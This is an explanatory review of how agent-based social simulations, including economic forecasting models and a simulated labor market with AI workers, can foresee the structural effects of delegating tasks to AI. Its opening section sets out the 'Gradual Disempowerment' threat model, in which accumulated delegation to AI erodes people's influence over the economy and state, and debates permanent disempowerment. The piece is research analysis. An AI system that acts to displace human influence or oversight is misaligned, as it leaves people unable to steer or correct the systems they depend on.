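# Social simulations as tools for foreseeing the structural effects of delegating to AI

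## What social simulations are and what they are asked to foresee

A social simulation is a computer program that models a population of people or organizations, each of which makes choices and reacts to the others. Researchers run it forward to see the combined effect of those choices. Ecologists, geographers, economists and health researchers all use such programs. In recent years, some researchers have let large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the simulated people's choices. A newer use is to foresee the structural effects of delegating to AI. Delegation means handing an AI a task or decision that a person or institution would otherwise have handled. Many delegations together may have a structural effect, which is a lasting change in how a society works, such as a change in who holds jobs, skills or decision power.

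*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegations which each make sense on their own can together reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. In its account, these systems serve human wants fairly well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labor about 60 percent, and governments everywhere need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The influence that comes from this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it. As AI takes over work and decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its purchasing may lose out to one that does not, so even firms that would rather not delegate face pressure to do so.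 If wages shrink, people have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as is already true of governments funded by oil revenue. Companies that grow rich on automation can then lobby for rules that favor more of it. People can keep losing influence even if no AI has bad intentions and every system follows its local instructions.

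The argument links a series of mechanisms, but nobody has measured the final outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that accumulated delegation is one way people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. But it calls the result permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence, so dependence on AI is not enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much is delegated, how fast, and how hard the delegation is to reverse.

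The structural effects of delegating to AI are hard to foresee because the harm comes from many delegations combined, and inspecting one will not reveal it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, distinguishes what happens to a single user from the more permanent and pervasive form that Kulveit and colleagues describe. History gives only loose parallels, since earlier machines left people indispensable. Indicators such as labor's share of GDP show a change only once it is under way, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of tipping points as an open research question. Nobody can run the experiment on a whole society, and even small trials raise an ethical problem. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses simulated people to study how reliance on AI erodes skill, because a trial might erode the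 skills of human participants. In a simulated society, a researcher can let the delegation happen and then examine its combined effect.

### How an agent-based model runs

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact. The researcher measures an aggregate outcome, which is a quantity that describes the whole population, such as unemployment, a vote share or a cooperation rate. The economist Thomas Schelling worked through the best-known example by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), before computing was cheap. He told readers they could check his results with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper. He wanted to know how far individual choices about where to live can divide a city by skin color when nobody organizes the division.

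Schelling's agents are 138 markers of two kinds, stars and zeros. Their environment is a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, which leaves 70 of the 208 squares empty. An agent's neighbors are the markers in the eight squares around it. An agent is discontented if fewer than half its neighbors are of its own kind, and it then moves to the nearest empty square where at least half are. Schelling scattered the markers at random and moved the discontented ones one at a time. Each move could make other agents discontented, so he continued until none were.

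No agent required more than half of its neighbors to be of its own kind, and at the start 43 of the 138 agents had fewer than they required. On average, 53 percent of a zero's neighbors were zeros and 46 percent of a star's neighbors were stars. By the time the agents stopped moving, those shares had risen to five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of agents with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54.

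Schelling then varied the share of like neighbors that agents demanded. When they demanded about a third, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbors for each unlike one, but when they demanded half, they ended up with more than four. Segregation rises steeply between demands of about 35 and 50 percent, and Schelling gives three compounding reasons. A stricter demand leaves more agents discontented at the outset, sends each mover into a denser cluster of its own kind, and makes each move unsettle more of the agents who had been content. A modest change in what individuals want can thus produce a large change in the overall pattern, and this kind of tipping point matters for delegation.

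A computer version runs in time steps, and at each step the agents check their situation and act. Their starting positions are random, and often so is the order in which they move. A number called the seed fixes a run's random draws, so a researcher can repeat the run exactly or pair it with another. Schelling found that changing the order of moves greatly altered the particular outcome but had little effect on its general character. From the same starting board, a different order left two-thirds of the agents with no neighbor of the other kind, compared with the roughly 40 percent reported above. One run is therefore weak evidence, so researchers use many seeds and report the average with its spread. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, do this for a version of Schelling's model in Mesa, a popular Python library. Their analysis tool only needs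 to be able to reset the model with a given seed, advance it one step, and return a chosen quantity, here the share of contented agents. It repeats the runs until the estimate reaches the required accuracy.

The same scheme extends to whole economies. Each agent has fixed attributes, such as its group on Schelling's board, and variables that change, such as its position. The model has parameters, such as the demanded share of like neighbors, and may also have model-wide variables. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) defines an agent-based model as a probability distribution for the present values of all the variables, given their past values, the attributes and the parameters. The definition does not require supply to equal demand at each step, so a run can pass through a crisis or a transition without first settling into balance.

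Rules can be written by hand only if somebody knows them, and nobody knows the rule by which a hospital manager decides whether to trust an AI with staffing. An alternative is to use language-model agents, which are simulated people or organizations whose choices a large language model generates from a description of who they are and what they face. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, express this as B = f(P, E), where behavior B follows from the population P and the environment E through an engine f, which may be a classical rule, a language model or a mixture. The behavior then changes the environment for the next step. Blando and colleagues tested a single language-model agent among roughly 320 agents on a 20 by 20 board, using the model only to tell similar neighbors from different ones. The overall dynamics did not change, the running time rose sharply, and the smaller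 language models they tried failed even simple versions of the task. This is a useful engineering check, but one agent in 320, answering a question with a single right answer, could hardly have changed the overall result. A population of language-model agents making open-ended choices is a much bigger step. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point out that researchers then lose the ability to read and question the rule, because a language model's way of deciding is encoded in weights that nobody can inspect in the same way.

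### A level, an effect or a mechanism

People use social simulations for three purposes. The first is to forecast a level, such as the unemployment rate in two years. The second is to estimate the effect of an intervention, such as how much higher unemployment will be if banks hand loan decisions to AI than if they keep making them. This effect is the difference between a run with the change and an otherwise identical run without it. The third is to explain a mechanism, such as how loan decisions could affect unemployment.

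Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention by splitting a simulation run into two branches at a chosen step. Both branches keep the same population and behavior engine, but the environment changes in one of them, and the researcher compares what follows. Starting both branches from the same seed removes some chance variation from the comparison.

Schelling was looking for a mechanism, and he warned that his numbers were "unlikely to have any quantitative analogue in the living world", though he thought comparisons between runs, such as the effect of a smaller minority, might carry over to some extent. He deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organized exclusion and the sorting of rich from poor. The notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model as profound about outcomes that nobody wants, but denies that it has any bearing on how racial segregation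 in America actually came about. A model can therefore explain a possible mechanism well even if that mechanism did not cause the case being studied.

An invented example shows that a model can forecast correctly and still miss the effect of a policy, or predict the effect correctly without having the right mechanism. Suppose that in some city 80 percent of the average resident's neighbors belong to the resident's own group, and that this figure has been stable for years. One modeler assumes that residents choose their neighbors, as in Schelling's model. Another assumes that landlords turn applicants away. Both adjust their models to give 80 percent, and both correctly forecast 80 percent for next year. The city then bans refusals by landlords, and the figure falls to 65. The first model has no landlords, so it wrongly predicts no change. The second predicts a fall to 60, which is close.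 A third model starts at 70 percent and falls to 55. It is ten points too low both before and after the ban, but it correctly predicts a 15-point fall. Its mechanism could still be wrong, since a crude rule that takes 15 points off for any new housing law would have predicted the same fall.

The intervention effect matters most to someone deciding whether to delegate, because unemployment in two years will depend on many other things too. But the level of unemployment still matters, because the effect of a small change can depend on the starting point. In Schelling's segregation model, for example, segregation rises steeply as the minimum share of similar neighbors that people want goes from a third to a half. A model with the wrong starting point may therefore also get the effect wrong.

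### Tests of validity

Researchers test simulations in several ways, and passing one test is often mistaken for passing another. Five tests need to be distinguished.

- *Plausibility to a reader.* Someone reads the agents' dialogue or the course of a run and judges whether it is believable. Taillandier and colleagues call the associated error the Fluency Fallacy: evaluators take a well-written justification for a sound decision. They propose measuring it by asking whether people's plausibility ratings separate valid decisions from invalid ones any better than chance.
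- *Reproduction of known patterns.* The run yields a regularity that researchers had already observed, such as clustered neighborhoods. Different rules can produce the same pattern, a problem known as equifinality, and the two models that both gave 80 percent are a case of it. Demanding several patterns at once, at different scales, rules out some of the wrong models.
- *Out-of-sample forecasting.* Researchers first carry out calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output or inputs match observed data. They then compare its forecasts with data that played no part in the fitting. Some models of national economies face this test. Language-model agents raise an extra difficulty, because the language model may have met the outcome in its training text. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate economic indices for periods after their model's knowledge ends.
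- *Prediction of an intervention effect.* Researchers compare the simulated difference with a real one, from an experiment or from a policy that reached some people and not others. Such comparisons are harder to come by, since reality does not run twice.
- *Robustness.* The result survives reasonable changes in design, wording or model, including a new seed, a paraphrased instruction to the agents or a different language model. This test needs no real-world data, and for the same reason it cannot show that a stable result is a correct one.

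Predictive validity is how well a simulation's outputs match real outcomes that its builders did not use, and it is assessed by the two tests that involve prediction. Researchers disagree about the predictive validity of language-model agents. Taillandier and colleagues consider these agents valuable for games and training, and conditionally valuable for exploring hypotheses. They hold that unconstrained language models cannot currently support precise numerical predictions, such as those of an election or a policy's impact, and they leave open whether later models will. Zhang and colleagues are more ambitious and list policy simulation and estimating economic indices among their system's uses.

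The structural effects of delegating to AI pose a further problem for all five tests, because a forecast of an effect that has not happened yet cannot be checked against an outcome. Confidence in such a forecast has to come from similar cases with recorded outcomes, such as a recession or an experiment with human subjects, and it weakens the more the delegation differs from those cases. The remaining questions are whether social simulations predict real aggregate outcomes, and if so which ones, and whether an AI asked to take over a task could consult a simulation to judge how the delegation would affect society.

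## Forecasting national economies with agent-based models

Most agent-based models of whole economies don't represent a particular country. Researchers simulate an invented but plausible economy and check that it has booms, slumps and a few very large firms, as real economies do. Very different models can pass this test. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) used a harder test in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. They built a model of Austria's economy and compared its forecasts of GDP, inflation and other aggregates with those of standard forecasting models. They report that it was the first agent-based model that could compete with the standard ones.

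### How the Austrian model works

The model has one agent for each person and each organization in Austria. The version for the end of 2010 has about 8.8 million people, of whom 4.7 million are economically active. It also has more than half a million firms, about 150,000 government bodies, a bank and a central bank.

Poledna and colleagues set the model's starting state from official statistics. The census gives the number of people outside the labor force, and business registers give the number of firms in each of 62 industries. An input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, gives the materials each industry needs per unit of output. Government accounts give the tax rates. The model therefore starts with Austria's GDP and industry sizes in the chosen quarter. Most parameters come directly from the data or from accounting identities, which leaves little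 room for tuning the model until it gives the right answer.

The model has many agents, but their behavior is not very detailed. Firms in the same industry differ in size but have the same output per worker. Everyone pays the average tax rate and expects the same growth and inflation.

A firm expects demand for its product to grow with the economy and plans its output to match. It bases its price on expected inflation and its costs. It needs labor, equipment and materials in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any one limits its output. If it runs short of cash, it asks the bank for a loan. Households spend about 94 percent of their disposable income on consumption, whether they live on wages, benefits or dividends. Workers who lose their jobs receive 55 percent of their former net pay.

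Each step of a run covers one quarter. Agents first form their expectations. The program then draws random shocks to those expectations and to exports, imports and government spending, which the model takes as given. Next, firms look for loans and workers in random order, then produce. Customers choose sellers at random but are more likely to pick a large or cheap one, so some firms end the quarter with unsold goods. Finally, the program updates every agent's accounts. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the damage can spread because its suppliers lose a customer, its workers lose their wages, and the bank writes off a loan and may have to lend less.

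The agents forecast growth with a very simple equation:

log Y(t) = α · log Y(t−1) + β + random error

Here Y(t) is the economy's output in quarter t. The agents re-estimate α and β from past data every quarter, and they forecast inflation with an equation of the same form. These equations ignore nearly everything that happens in the economy, but Poledna and colleagues argue that people who cannot understand the whole system might reasonably settle on the best simple rule. The output equation also drives the model's growth. In practice α is close to 1, and if it is exactly 1, the equation predicts steady growth at the rate β. Firms plan for the growth they expect, and unless they run short of workers, materials or money, their combined output grows at that rate.

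To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from the same quarter, with different random draws, and averaged the results. Each run covered up to 12 quarters. They did this for 39 starting quarters between early 2010 and late 2019. The errors were almost the same with 400 or 600 runs.

### Where it wins and where it loses

Four other types of model served as benchmarks for the agent-based model. An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, much as the agents do. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series together, each from the recent values of all of them. A vector error correction model (VECM) is a VAR that also uses long-run relationships between the series. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type that central banks use most, derives the economy's path from the assumption that households and firms plan optimally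 and understand how the economy works.

The table gives each model's typical error, in percent, in forecasting the level of Austrian GDP. The measure is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives more weight to large misses. Some figures are converted from the percentage gains and losses that Poledna and colleagues report.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
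|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Autoregression | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Agent-based model | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The agent-based model has half the VAR's error at three years, but the VAR is the least accurate of the models it is compared with. The VECM is more accurate at every horizon. The agent-based model's errors are almost the same as those of the autoregression, a single equation without agents. This may be because the model's firms plan their output with an equation of the same kind.

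Results for other variables are mixed. For inflation, the agent-based model is up to 10 percent more accurate than the VAR over the first two quarters and level with it after that. For household consumption, its error is 16 percent larger than the autoregression's at one quarter and 20 percent smaller at three years. The DSGE model's three-year error for consumption is 49 percent smaller than the autoregression's. For investment, the agent-based model is slightly less accurate than the autoregression at every horizon. It forecasts interest rates far better than the DSGE model, whose errors are more than double the autoregression's. Its worst result is for real estate, where its three-year error is almost four times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues attribute this to the method statisticians use to estimate rents for the national accounts, which the model does not represent.

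Given the number of forecasts, most of these differences are too small to be statistically significant. Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model is competitive, and the figures support that claim.

In another version, the models received actual data on exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error for GDP fell from 3.0 to about 1.3 percent, so more than half of the error had come from factors the model is not designed to explain.

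### Thirty-eight countries and three crises

The earlier test covered one country over one decade, which is a small sample. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extended it to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each agent in the new model stands for a thousand real people or firms. The model also adds a housing market, several competing banks, and households that differ in wealth and in the share of income they spend.

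Unlike Poledna and colleagues, they fitted some of the behavior to past growth. They picked seven parameters, five that affect how much firms plan to produce and two that affect how firms set prices. Three of the seven are on/off switches, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, they ran the model with many random values of the other four parameters and trained a neural network to estimate which values had produced a given result. They then gave the network the average growth of five real series, including GDP and inflation, from 1990 to early 2013. They kept the combination with the lowest error for GDP over the same years.

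Wiese and colleagues' fitted model had lower errors than both an autoregression and the Austrian model's design in 33 of the 38 countries, for every aggregate they considered. This is better evidence than the Austrian result because it covers so many economies. But they chose the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most, and if they judged that partly on the test years, the comparison makes their model look better than it is.

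In all 38 countries, the fitting turned off all three switches. These control whether a firm makes its own growth forecast, whether its prices respond to demand for its own product, and whether they respond to its own costs. The Bank of Canada's version of the Austrian model had introduced these rules to make firms more realistic. Real firms surely look at their own costs when they set prices, yet the forecasts were better without that rule, so a model's accuracy on GDP is poor evidence that its agents behave like real ones.

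Crises are a harder test, because a forecast that continues the recent trend will miss them. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, report that an agent-based model of the euro area can predict a crisis without an external shock. An earlier version, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (2023), gives the details. The main addition to the Austrian design is a rule that ties a firm's borrowing to the market value of its buildings and equipment. This rule creates a loop that economists call a financial accelerator. When asset prices fall, firms can borrow less, so they invest less. The economy weakens, asset prices fall further, and credit tightens again.

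Hommes and Poledna gave the model data up to the end of 2006 and simulated the next three years. The model produced a recession at about the time the real one was at its worst, but a milder one. The DSGE model and the autoregression predicted continued growth. When Hommes and Poledna removed the financial accelerator, the recession disappeared and the forecast looked much like the DSGE model's. When they kept the accelerator and added the actual fall in exports, the annual GDP figures matched the real ones almost exactly. In the model, then, tight credit is enough to start a recession, and the collapse of world trade makes it as deep as the real one.

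The agent-based model looks weaker when judged by average error. For forecasts that started in 2007 and 2008, its error for GDP was 59 percent larger than the VAR's one quarter ahead and 6 percent larger at one year. It was more accurate than the VAR only at longer horizons, with an error 53 percent smaller at three years. The DSGE model did not foresee the crisis from 2006, but it had smaller errors for GDP than the agent-based model up to two years ahead. Over the whole period from 2005 to 2019, the two models were about equal on GDP, and at three years both had errors about 70 percent smaller than an autoregression's.

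The agent-based model did best in the European debt crisis. Growth in the euro area was zero or negative for eight consecutive quarters from the spring of 2011. The DSGE model and the autoregression, using data up to the end of 2010, forecast growth of about half a percent in each of those quarters. The agent-based model predicted persistently low growth. Its three-year errors for GDP were about half the autoregression's, while the DSGE model's were 37 percent larger than the autoregression's. However, the agent-based model's inflation forecasts were worse than the autoregression's at every horizon. Hommes and Poledna also used the model to look for causes of the slump. Adding the actual cuts in government spending made little difference, so they concluded that firms' weak finances explained much more of the slump than austerity did.

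### Were the forecasts free of hindsight?

The researchers made nearly all of these forecasts after the events. The tests are out-of-sample in the usual sense, but the researchers' knowledge of the outcomes can still influence the forecasts.

Poledna and colleagues tested their model with data that forecasters could not yet have had. Statistical offices revise GDP figures for years, and the test used the final versions. Austria's input-output tables come out four to five years late, so nobody could have started the model in 2010 with the table for 2010. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that earlier tests of DSGE models also used revised data. The comparison between models may still be fair, since the rival models also used revised figures, but the errors are probably smaller than a forecaster would have had at the time.

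A model's design is harder to protect from hindsight than its data. After 2008, many economists concluded that the standard models had failed because they left out finance, and they called for models with credit constraints. Hommes and Poledna built such a model and tested it on the 2008 crisis. In that test they gave the model no data from 2008, but they knew what had happened that year. A modeler in 2006 could have included any of dozens of possible weaknesses, and could not have known that collateral would be the one that mattered. However, the model also had low average errors from starting points between 2005 and 2016, many of them in calmer years, so it does not simply predict a crisis every time.

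A forecast published before the event avoids both problems. Poledna and colleagues released one in a policy brief in April 2020, a few weeks into Austria's first COVID-19 lockdown. They took the layoffs in each industry from the Austrian employment service and the fall in trade from a scenario by the consultancy Oxford Economics, and assumed that about 65 percent of companies would use the government's short-time work scheme. The model predicted that GDP would shrink by slightly more than 6 percent in 2020, and it shrank by 6.6 percent.

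The result is impressive but was partly luck. The projection assumed that the shutdown would end in mid-May, but Austria imposed a second wave of restrictions that autumn. Since the projection left out the economic damage from those restrictions and still came close, other errors must have offset this omission. The forecast for 2021 was growth of more than 2.5 percent, close to what Austria's main forecasting institutes expected at the time. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, puts actual growth that year at 4.6 percent.

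Central banks would be the natural place to build a longer forecasting record. The Bank of Canada has adopted a version of the Austrian model, called CANVAS, alongside its main models, and Jaraiz credits the Bank of Italy with BeforeIT.jl, a software framework for building models of this kind. Adoption shows that professional forecasters find the approach useful. But neither bank seems to have published a dated series of forecasts from its model, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with what happened.

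### Two thousand agents and one table

The Austrian model needs a supercomputer. Jaraiz built DEPLOYERS, a model that runs on a desktop computer, to find out how much of that effort is necessary. It has about 2,000 workers, 32 for each of 64 industries, who organize themselves into about 340 firms. Its main input is a single input-output table, and the only other data are the size of the workforce and an estimate of the normal unemployment rate.

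The model's agents make no forecasts, and it has no central bank that reacts to events. A worker who notices unmet demand starts a firm, and a firm whose wealth falls below zero closes. Prices move up or down by half a percent a month. At first the program subsidizes production so that firms survive long enough to find suppliers and customers. It withdraws the subsidies once unemployment and spending have settled, usually 20 to 25 years into the simulation. The next 12 months are the forecast. Jaraiz fits a straight line through monthly GDP, takes its slope as the growth rate for the following year, and averages over 12 random seeds.

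For Austria, Jaraiz's model had an average error of 1.22 percentage points of growth over the nine years from 2011 to 2019. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal (2011 and 2016 to 2019), the average error was 0.42 points. The International Monetary Fund's autumn forecasts missed by 0.78 points in those five years, and the model of Poledna and colleagues missed by 0.60, even though it had the actual figures for trade and government spending. Over all nine years, both had smaller errors than Jaraiz's model, at 0.79 points for the Fund and 0.51 for Poledna and colleagues.

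In the quiet years, two models with completely different agents but the same input-output table make similarly good forecasts. Jaraiz concludes that the accuracy must come mostly from the table and that the agents' behavior matters little. Jaraiz adds that a model with no fitted parameters cannot overfit to noise in past data.

Quiet years are easy to forecast. A guess of 2 percent growth every year would have missed by only 0.54 points in the five normal years, and a constant guess of 2.57 percent, the model's own average forecast, would have missed by 0.49. The simulation improves on these guesses by about a tenth of a point. Jaraiz accepts that five years are too few for a significance test, but still takes the gain as a sign of real predictive content. Over all nine years, the model missed by 1.22 points, while a guess of 2 percent every year would have missed by about 0.84, calculated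 from the growth figures that Jaraiz tabulates.

The choice of years matters just as much. Jaraiz classes 2012 to 2015 as crisis years because of the European debt crisis and its aftermath, and says this classification rests on documented events, not on the model's errors. Even if that is so, the two are hard to separate for this model, because it forecasts growth of between about 2 and 3 percent for Austria every year. Any event that pushes growth well below that range produces both a large error and a good reason to call the year abnormal. Jaraiz counts 2014 and 2015 as crisis years for Austria, which grew slowly, but as normal years for Sweden, which grew by 2.7 and 4.5 percent. As Jaraiz acknowledges, nobody can tell in advance whether the coming year will be normal, so a forecaster using the model would have to expect the larger error.

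The model's forecasts for Germany were too high in all nine years, by 3.7 percentage points on average. It predicted growth of 4 to 6.6 percent, while actual growth was mostly between 0.4 and 2.7 percent. Jaraiz finds a disturbance for almost every year, including the arrival of refugees in 2015, new emissions tests for cars in 2018 and the trade war between the United States and China. If all of these count as disturbances, Germany had hardly any normal years in the decade, so the claim that the model works in normal years cannot be tested there.

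The bias for France was 2.76 points, excluding 2017, when the model's forecast was 9.3 points too high, and 2018, when it was 11.7 points too low. With those years included, the average error is about 4.5 points. Jaraiz attributes much of the upward bias to a loop in which the model's households add to their wealth by making purchases, which leads them to buy more. Germany's dependence on exports is another possible cause. Simulating Germany together with France, the Netherlands and Britain hardly changed the error, but the countries did not yet trade with one another during the run, so exports may still be part of the explanation.

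These failures suggest that the table is not the main source of the model's accuracy. The German and French tables have the same format and the same 64 industries as the Austrian one, yet a rule about household spending was enough to spoil the forecasts. Similarly, when Hommes and Poledna added the financial accelerator, a single rule about borrowing, the forecast changed from steady growth to recession. The choice of rules starts to matter when something unusual happens. In quiet years, most reasonable rules produce nearly the same GDP, so the forecasts cannot show which rules are right.

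### What a good GDP forecast leaves untested

Widespread delegation to AI would change how many workers a firm needs, what it buys, and who receives the income. The forecasting tests hold these things nearly constant. Poledna and colleagues take each industry's input needs from the latest input-output table, run the model for at most three years, and then start again from new data. If the economy's structure drifts, the new data correct the model before the error can build up. The researchers list long-term productivity growth as something they still need to add.

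The modellers came closest to studying a structural change when they compared a run with the lockdown to a run without it. But they could estimate the size of that shock from the first weeks of layoffs, and they knew that closing restaurants reduces their output. Nobody has an equally direct figure for what happens when companies hand their bookkeeping to AI.

If Austrian companies delegated their bookkeeping to AI, a researcher might represent this in the model by raising output per worker. Firms would need fewer bookkeepers, and part of the savings on wages would become profits and be paid to their owners as dividends. The model assumes that every household spends 94 percent of its disposable income, so an owner would spend as much of an extra thousand euros as a bookkeeper would. If owners save a larger share than bookkeepers do, the model will underestimate how far consumer spending falls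 and how many other people lose their jobs as a result.

The GDP forecasts for the 2010s would hardly have revealed such a mistake. As long as wages and profits keep roughly the same shares of national income, a single average spending rate gives nearly the right total. Wiese and colleagues let the rate differ between households, but they also changed many other things, so their lower errors do not show whether this rule helped. To test the rule, researchers would need to compare the predicted and actual changes in spending in a case where income moved from workers to owners.

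## AI workers in a simulated labor market

The models of national economies contain no AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) describes a much smaller simulation in which AI systems enter a labor market as workers. They apply for jobs, go through screening, and compete with people for positions. Fofanah treats hiring an AI worker and buying AI software as the same event, because either way a firm fills a position at some cost per period. Each position that goes to an AI is one delegation, and the structural effect is the change in human employment after all firms have made their own choices.

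### How the market runs

The market has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. People differ in skill, and they accept lower wages the longer they are unemployed. AI workers differ in capability and cost a fixed amount per period. They follow simple rules, and no language model makes any of the decisions. The AI workers first arrive in period 40, and from then on each period has six steps:

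1. New AI workers arrive.
2. Some existing jobs end.
3. Firms add or cut positions.
4. People and AI workers apply for openings.
5. Firms screen the applicants and hire.
6. Firms replace people with AI where this saves enough money.

People find openings through a matching function, a standard device in labor economics for representing the fact that job seekers and employers take time to find each other. It gives the number of meetings M from the number of unemployed people U and the number of vacancies V:

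M = 0.6 · U^0.5 · V^0.5

With 100 unemployed people and 64 vacancies, there are 48 meetings in a period. Each meeting leads to one application, so about half of the unemployed don't apply anywhere. AI workers skip this process, and each one without a job applies to five firms every period. A firm gives each opening to the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and it chooses a person over an AI if they cost the same.

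In the last step, a firm dismisses a person if a capable AI is available and the wage saving over 12 periods is larger than the cost of firing. Suppose the human wage is 1 per period and firing someone costs 2. An AI that costs 0.7 per period saves 3.6 over 12 periods, so the firm replaces the person. An AI that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, so the firm keeps the person.

The rule for adding positions matters most for the results. The revenue from a firm's nth position is

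MR(n) = 1.2 · (8/n)^(1/ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1 percent. Each extra position brings in less than the one before, because the firm has to lower its price to sell more. The firm subtracts the expected cost of a hire, multiplies the result by the chance of filling the position, and adds the position if the answer is more than 0.05. It cuts a position if openings stay unfilled for six periods.

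Fofanah ran each version of the model with 30 seeds and compared each run with a run that had the same seed but no AI workers. In the main version, demand has an elasticity of 2 and an AI costs 70 percent of the human wage. The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and leaves 12.2 fewer people employed. The number of positions grows from 250 to 312, and AI workers hold about a third of the jobs at the end. The increase in unemployment is largest at the start, at 8.3 points in the period when AI arrives and 9.1 points in the next. It then falls to 2.9 points as firms expand, and is 4.5 points at the end.

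To separate layoffs from lost hiring, Fofanah raised the firing cost until no firm dismissed anyone. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, because AI workers filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. Allowing dismissals accounts for the other 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs. Firms then dismissed 21.5 people in an average run, and all but about four of them were working again at the end. Dismissals reduced employment by more than four because the dismissed workers competed for openings with other job seekers as well as with AI workers.

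The table shows how the results change with the elasticity of demand and the cost of AI.

| Elasticity of demand | AI cost, % of wage | Rise in unemployment, points | Fewer people employed | Dismissals per run | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 22 | 291 |
| 2 | 70 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 14 | 349 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 | 367 |
| 2 | 80 | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
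| 2 | 90 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 2 | 100 | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from 3.5 to 4.6 points, but it reflects only the variation from random draws. The result ranges from 0.3 to 9.2 points depending on the elasticity and cost chosen, and rises to 23.7 if firms cannot add or cut positions. Estimating the effect for a real industry would therefore require knowing how its customers respond to lower prices, and running more seeds would not help with that.

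The model also starts with unemployment far above that of any normal economy. The rate is about 32 percent after AI arrives, which implies about 28 percent without it. Fofanah acknowledges that the parameters are stylized and that the results show a mechanism but do not estimate its size in real markets. The comparison introduces the whole AI workforce at once, so dividing the effect by the number of AI workers would not give the effect of a single hire.

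### Why cheaper AI displaces fewer people

In Fofanah's model, unemployment rises more than twice as much when AI costs the same as a person as when it costs 70 percent as much, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

As AI gets more expensive, dismissals stop, but firms also stay smaller, which hurts people more than the end of dismissals helps them. Suppose again that the human wage is 1. With an elasticity of 2, a firm's twelfth position brings in 0.98, so the firm will open it if it expects to pay 0.7 but not if it expects to pay 1. AI workers end up with between 35 and 38 percent of the jobs at every price, so the number left for people depends largely on the total number of jobs. Elasticity also affects how large firms become. The twelfth position brings in 1.14 if the elasticity is 8 but only 0.92 if it is 1.5, so firms with price-sensitive customers have more reason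 to grow.

Economists have long made the underlying argument. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, lists the response of consumer demand among the main factors that determine whether a technology creates or destroys jobs. Fofanah's more surprising result, that AI does the most damage when it offers no saving, depends on several assumptions that are easier to doubt.

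Wages are fixed in the simulation. In a real market, when AI costs as much as a person, unemployed people could offer to work for less. They would then win more of the openings, and firms might expand because labor had become cheaper. Some of the damage would be lower pay instead of unemployment.

Wages do change in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 1,000 workers with characteristics drawn from Chinese statistics. A language model chooses whether each worker learns new skills, changes occupation, stays put or stops working. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths widens under repeated AI shocks, but the rules build in much of this result. A worker who succeeds in learning new skills earns 21 percent more, and one who stays in a job highly exposed to AI loses 25 percent of their pay. The starting population closely matches official figures,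 but that match does not test the predicted wages. The simulation also has no market for products, so cheap AI cannot lead firms to expand. Neither model can therefore show how many jobs lower wages would save.

Fofanah also assumes that AI workers face no delay in finding and starting work. This is why they can take more than a third of the jobs without being any cheaper than people. When Fofanah cut the number of applications from five per period to one, with AI at the same price as people, the rise in unemployment only fell from 9.2 to 8.5 points. AI workers still apply every period, lose no applications to faulty screening and never hold out for better pay. In practice, a company that adopts AI has to choose a system, connect it to its records and reorganize the work around it. *AI and jobs* reports that many traditional companies have changed little in how they organize work, even where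 AI makes individual employees more productive. If each AI hire took several periods, people would have more time to fill the openings first.

A third assumption is that a firm can open a position because AI is cheap and then give it to a person who costs more, if no cheaper applicant who is good enough is available. This is why people benefit from the expansion in the simulation. A real firm that could only afford the position at the AI's price would probably keep it for an AI.

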